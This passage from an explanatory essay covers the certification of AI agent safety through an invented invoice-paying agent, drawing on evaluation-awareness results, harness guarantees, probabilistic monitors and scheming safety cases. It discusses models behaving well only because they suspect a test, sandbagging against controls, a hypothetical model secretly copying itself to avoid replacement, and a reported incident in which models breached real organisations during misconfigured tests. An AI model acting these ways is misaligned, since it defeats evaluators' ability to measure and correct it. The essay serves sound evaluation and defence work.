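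According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, scoring 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third task. But Apollo also read the model's reasoning, and in 52% of these samples it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, compared with 0% of the counterfactual samples.

The good scores are evidence that GPT-5.5 did not sandbag in this set-up. They don't show how it would respond when tempted to do something harmful, since the right behaviour here was just to answer the questions. The signs that the model noticed the test don't prove deception, because a model can notice a test and still behave as it always does.

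A simple calculation shows what is at stake for a certificate. Suppose an agent recognises a share w of its tests, behaves perfectly in those, and otherwise fails at its normal rate p. Testers will then observe a failure rate of

(1 − w) × p

If w were 52% for the invoice agent, the true failure rate would be about 2.1 times the observed one, and an upper bound of 1.0% would rise to 2.1%. If the agent recognised every test, it could get a perfect score whatever its true failure rate. The correction is only an illustration, because an agent can suspect a test without revealing it in its written reasoning, and it may recognise the most important scenarios most easily.

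Testers can make it harder for a model to recognise a test. For the invoice agent, they can restore the real records of a past working day, which should look more genuine than an invented company with three suppliers. They can also compare the agent's behaviour in tests with its monitored behaviour at work, and inspect the model's reasoning where the developer allows it. OpenAI has given Apollo and METR such access since GPT-5, but its playbook leaves open how outsiders should test a model's tendency to misbehave. No method can yet rule out that a model behaves well only because it suspects a test.

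### From questionnaires to agents

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young make a more basic objection, that many safety assessments don't test agents at all. They call these assessments questionnaires. Each one describes a situation in a few sentences and asks a model what it would do, often with a list of possible answers. In one example, the model plays a babysitter who must choose between keeping the child safe and exposing it to something lethal.

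To conclude from the answers that an agent will behave safely, a reader has to make two assumptions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call them scaffold-generalization and situation-generalization:

1. The model's answers carry over to its behaviour once a harness lets it act.
2. Its behaviour carries over from one relevant real situation to another.

They mainly dispute the first assumption. They argue that an agent differs from a model answering questions in what it receives, what it can do, how long it interacts with its surroundings, and how it processes information. In their invented example, a model reads in a questionnaire that a safer version will replace it tomorrow, and is asked whether it would secretly copy itself. A deployed agent would instead see messages about lunch, a fire-safety document and a cheerful email about a new model version. It would have to work out that the email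 was about its own replacement, and it would not be given "copy yourself" as an option.

The cited evidence supports the same conclusion, but its strength varies. The most relevant of the cited studies found that models which usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out as agents, without any special attack. Other results concern ability. In one, a model with tools correctly answered 27.3% of a set of questions about dates, compared with 3.9% for a similar model without tools. This shows that tools change what a model can do, but not that they make it less safe. The most direct evidence would come from giving many models a questionnaire, running them as agents in the same situations, and measuring how well their answers predicted their actions.

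Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary, and the gap may be small for some harnesses. Gringras found changes of less than one percentage point with two common harness designs, although the agents were still answering benchmark questions. The burden of proof still falls on anyone who uses a questionnaire to certify an agent, because answering a questionnaire is so different from acting as an agent.

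The objection is much weaker against the invoice agent's certificate. Its testers ran the actual harness and checked the bank ledger, so they didn't need the first assumption. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young themselves recommend testing agents in realistic scenarios. The testers still need the second assumption, which passing 300 scenarios doesn't establish.

They also propose a way to check whether a test measures the property it is named after. Researchers can train a model to have a known dangerous tendency and see whether the test detects it across several harnesses and situations. The manufacturer's testers could build a version of the invoice agent that favours one supplier's false invoices. If this version passed all 300 scenarios, then passing the suite would not be evidence that an agent is free of that kind of favouritism. If the suite detected the favouritism, the testers would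 know that it can catch at least one such agent, though it might miss one that hides its tendency during tests.

### Limits that hold whatever the model does

A limit in the payment tool's code can support a general claim because it holds for any model, provided the agent has no other way to pay. If the tool refuses to pay out more than €50,000 a day in total, the agent can't lose more than that in a day, even in a situation nobody listed or when a fraudster controls every word the model writes. The limit doesn't restrict how often the agent makes wrong payments within that total.

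Safety engineers have long limited how reliable they assume software to be. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that barred anyone from assuming safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that needed a lower risk had to add separate protection.

A spending cap is a simple rule, but other limits depend on what has happened before. In *AI Harness*, Zhong and Zhu (2026) study when a harness can guarantee that an agent never enters an unacceptable state. In their model, the AI first proposes an action. The harness sees the proposal and chooses an intervention, such as accepting, changing, delaying or blocking it. The outside world responds only after that, perhaps with a dropped connection.

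Let K be the set of acceptable states. For any set C within K, the states from which the harness can guarantee that the next state is in C are

Pre(C) = {x in K : for every proposal a, there is an intervention u such that every disturbance d leads to a state in C}

The calculation starts with the set of all acceptable states and removes any state from which the harness can't guarantee that the agent's next state will also be in the set. Other states may have relied on the removed ones to meet this condition, so the calculation repeats the step until there is nothing left to remove. If the agent's starting state is still in the set, the harness can keep the agent in acceptable states indefinitely.

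However, the harness may be unable to determine the exact state. It then needs one intervention that is safe in every state consistent with its observations. Suppose the connection drops while the invoice agent is paying €4,000, and the model proposes to pay again. That is correct if the first payment failed, but if it succeeded, the supplier gets the money twice. A harness that can only resend the payment or mark it as complete has no response that is safe in both cases.

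The next round of the calculation would remove any state in which the harness has just started a payment, because the connection might drop. Only a harness that never paid anyone could still get a guarantee. Zhong and Zhu therefore separate a certificate for staying safe from one for finishing the task. A third response, holding the payment until the bank's ledger shows what happened, solves the safety problem. A message confirming that the bank received the command wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't show whether the money moved.

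Zhong and Zhu prove that discarding history can destroy a guarantee that a fuller model would support, even if the simpler model includes every proposal the AI might make. In the worst case, no certifiable state remains. They also prove that seeing the proposal can restore a guarantee when it reveals which hidden state the agent is in. In tests with real models, the predicted problems appeared when the researchers removed status information or checks on effects, or restricted the allowed interventions.

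The guarantees apply only to a finite model whose states, proposals, interventions and disturbances someone has listed. This is a demanding condition for a language model. If it might propose any tool command in any state, you can't infer anything certain about the hidden state from its proposal, and the second theorem doesn't help. Omitting a disturbance is worse. If nobody listed the possibility that the bank's ledger is an hour out of date, the harness could hold the payment, check the ledger, and still pay twice.

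Littlewood and Strigini raised the same concern about mathematical proofs of software in 1993. A proof may contain a mistake, and even a correct proof applies only to a description of the product and its surroundings. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

### Rules that depend on uncertain facts

A harness can't enforce some rules with certainty because it has to judge whether a condition holds. For instance, an agent might be forbidden to send confidential information to outsiders, but the program that detects such information makes mistakes. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor for such rules. It intercepts each tool call, calculates the highest possible probability that the call would break a rule, and blocks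 the call if that probability exceeds a set threshold.

In one example, an agent wants to send text based on two earlier messages to an outside service. A classifier gives a 45% probability that the first message refers to a confidential matter and 25% for the second. A monitor that compares each probability separately with a 50% threshold would allow the call. But the monitor should consider the probability that at least one message is confidential. That probability is 59% if the two events are independent and 70% (45% + 25%) if they never occur together. The new monitor doesn't assume independence, so it has to allow for the 70% and blocks the call.

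Calculating the exact worst case takes too long when a run has many uncertain facts, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster calculation that may overestimate the risk but never underestimates it. The monitor may therefore block some acceptable calls. On benchmarks for agents that use terminals and tools, they report a better balance between security and usefulness than earlier methods.

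This check works for tool calls that nobody tested in advance, but its input probabilities still come from tests. To get them, an engineer runs each detector on a representative set of examples and calculates a Clopper–Pearson bound on its failure rate. If the examples aren't representative, the monitor's figure is wrong too. Solko-Breslin and colleagues also assume that an attacker can't bypass the monitor, change its rules or affect how often the detectors fail. The last assumption, which their study doesn't validate, is the hardest to accept for the invoice agent, because a fraudster writes the document that a detector has to check.

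### Exact bounds on a model's replies

A third method uses the probabilities that the model itself assigns to every possible next token. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses this to calculate bounds on the probability that a model's reply to a given prompt satisfies a rule.

BEAVER builds a tree of possible replies. At each step, it takes the most probable branch it hasn't settled. If the reply is unfinished, the program asks the model for the probabilities of all possible next tokens and adds them as new branches. If the reply is complete, a checker decides whether it satisfies the rule. At any moment,

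lower bound = total probability of complete replies that satisfy the rule

upper bound = 1 − total probability of complete replies that break it

Suppose the prompt contains an invoice with a hidden instruction. So far, BEAVER has found acceptable replies with a total probability of 93% and replies that pay the wrong account with a total probability of 4%. The remaining 3% is unsettled, so the probability of an acceptable reply is between 93% and 96%, with no sampling error. If a tester instead drew 20 replies at random from a model that paid the wrong account 4% of the time, they would see no wrong payments in 44% of such tests.

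Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models for leaks of private data, insecure code and toxic language. With the same computing budget, BEAVER identified up to 7.6 times more prompts as risky than a sampling-based method. The researchers then drew prompts at random from a distribution of hostile contexts and found, with 95% confidence, that for each model and task at least 42% of the contexts in that distribution were risky.

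These results can show danger more easily than safety. A bound for one prompt doesn't apply to another, and extending it to a population of prompts again requires random sampling. The bound describes the model's unaltered probabilities, so a product that chooses words differently needs a new calculation. The checker must always give the same verdict on the same reply and can't use any other information, such as a bank ledger. The method also needs the full list of token probabilities, which the developer can get but someone renting the model usually can't.

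Each reply is only one step in an agent's task. The invoice agent's next input depends on the bank, the order database and the supplier, and BEAVER has no probabilities for those. The manufacturer could use BEAVER to find out how likely the model is to issue a wrong payment command after reading a particular invoice, but would still need the payment cap to limit the damage.

### A condition that failed

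Each of these guarantees depends on conditions outside its calculation. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, which dated back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

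A cybersecurity test has a model carry out attacks on the condition that it can reach only practice targets. The model's score may look normal even if that condition fails. The invoice agent's testers could make a similar mistake by connecting the agent to the real bank instead of a practice account. The agent would then pay the test invoices with the company's real money, but the grader would still find the expected ledger entries and the report would show an ordinary pass rate.

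Testers can check such a condition directly. Before each series of tests, a script could try to reach an outside address and the real bank, and the tests would start only if both attempts failed. Repeating the check during the tests would catch a later change in the settings. The check would still miss any route the script didn't try, so the testers also need to watch for unexpected traffic.

### Joining test results to other arguments

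A safety case brings scenario results, enforced limits and their conditions into one argument. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, show how this could work for a particularly difficult risk. They define scheming as an AI system covertly and strategically pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. They divide the probability that it causes an unacceptable outcome into three factors:

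Pr(it can scheme) × Pr(it will scheme, if it can) × Pr(an unacceptable outcome, if it does)

A developer can argue that any of these factors is small. Tests might show that the model lacks the awareness and planning that scheming requires, that it would try but couldn't do serious harm, or that controls would stop it. Balesni and colleagues don't think the science is ready for a case that relies mainly on the model's good intentions.

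The first argument becomes harder to make as models improve. A model that shows signs of recognising a test in half of the samples has some of the awareness in question. The argument from controls holds up better because testers assume the worst about the model. They could instruct the invoice agent's model to steal as much as possible and then see whether the payment tool and the clerk stop it. The result doesn't depend on whether the model normally behaves well. But the model could deliberately attack badly to make the controls look strong, so people or other models should attack them too.

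The table sketches a safety case for the invoice agent, with invented details that include a test without a single failure.

| Claim | Evidence | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1.0% of ordinary invoices lead to a failure | 300 random invoices without a failure | Same configuration and mix of invoices; reliable grader |
| Hidden text rarely redirects a payment | Three weeks of hostile testing | Attackers no more capable than the testers |
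| The agent can't pay out more than €50,000 in a day | Direct tests of the payment tool and a search for other routes | No other route to the bank; nobody raises the cap |
| Staff discover wrong payments within a day | Exercises with planted payments | Someone compares the ledger with the orders every day |

The last two claims protect the company if the first two turn out to be wrong. To estimate the remaining risk, the manufacturer can use a cautious rule that Littlewood and Strigini describe, which is to assume that the system fails whenever one of its conditions does:

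Pr(loss above the cap) ≤ Pr(loss above the cap, if the conditions hold) + Pr(a condition fails)

Suppose the first term is practically zero and the manufacturer's engineers think there is a 1% chance each year that someone opens another route to the bank or raises the cap without approval. The bound is then about 1% a year. Running 30,000 scenarios instead of 300 wouldn't lower it, but a daily check of the cap and the bank permissions might.

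The 1% is a judgement, and people disagree about how useful such figures are. Balesni and colleagues use probabilities to organise the argument but expect today's numerical estimates to be badly calibrated. Littlewood and Strigini consider probability the natural way to express doubt about an assumption, though they acknowledge that some engineers they respect reject such numbers altogether. A rough figure is enough for the manufacturer to compare its options. Even if the engineers' estimate is five times too high or too low, the conditions remain the largest known source of risk of a loss above the cap, so the manufacturer should fund checks on them before it funds more scenarios.
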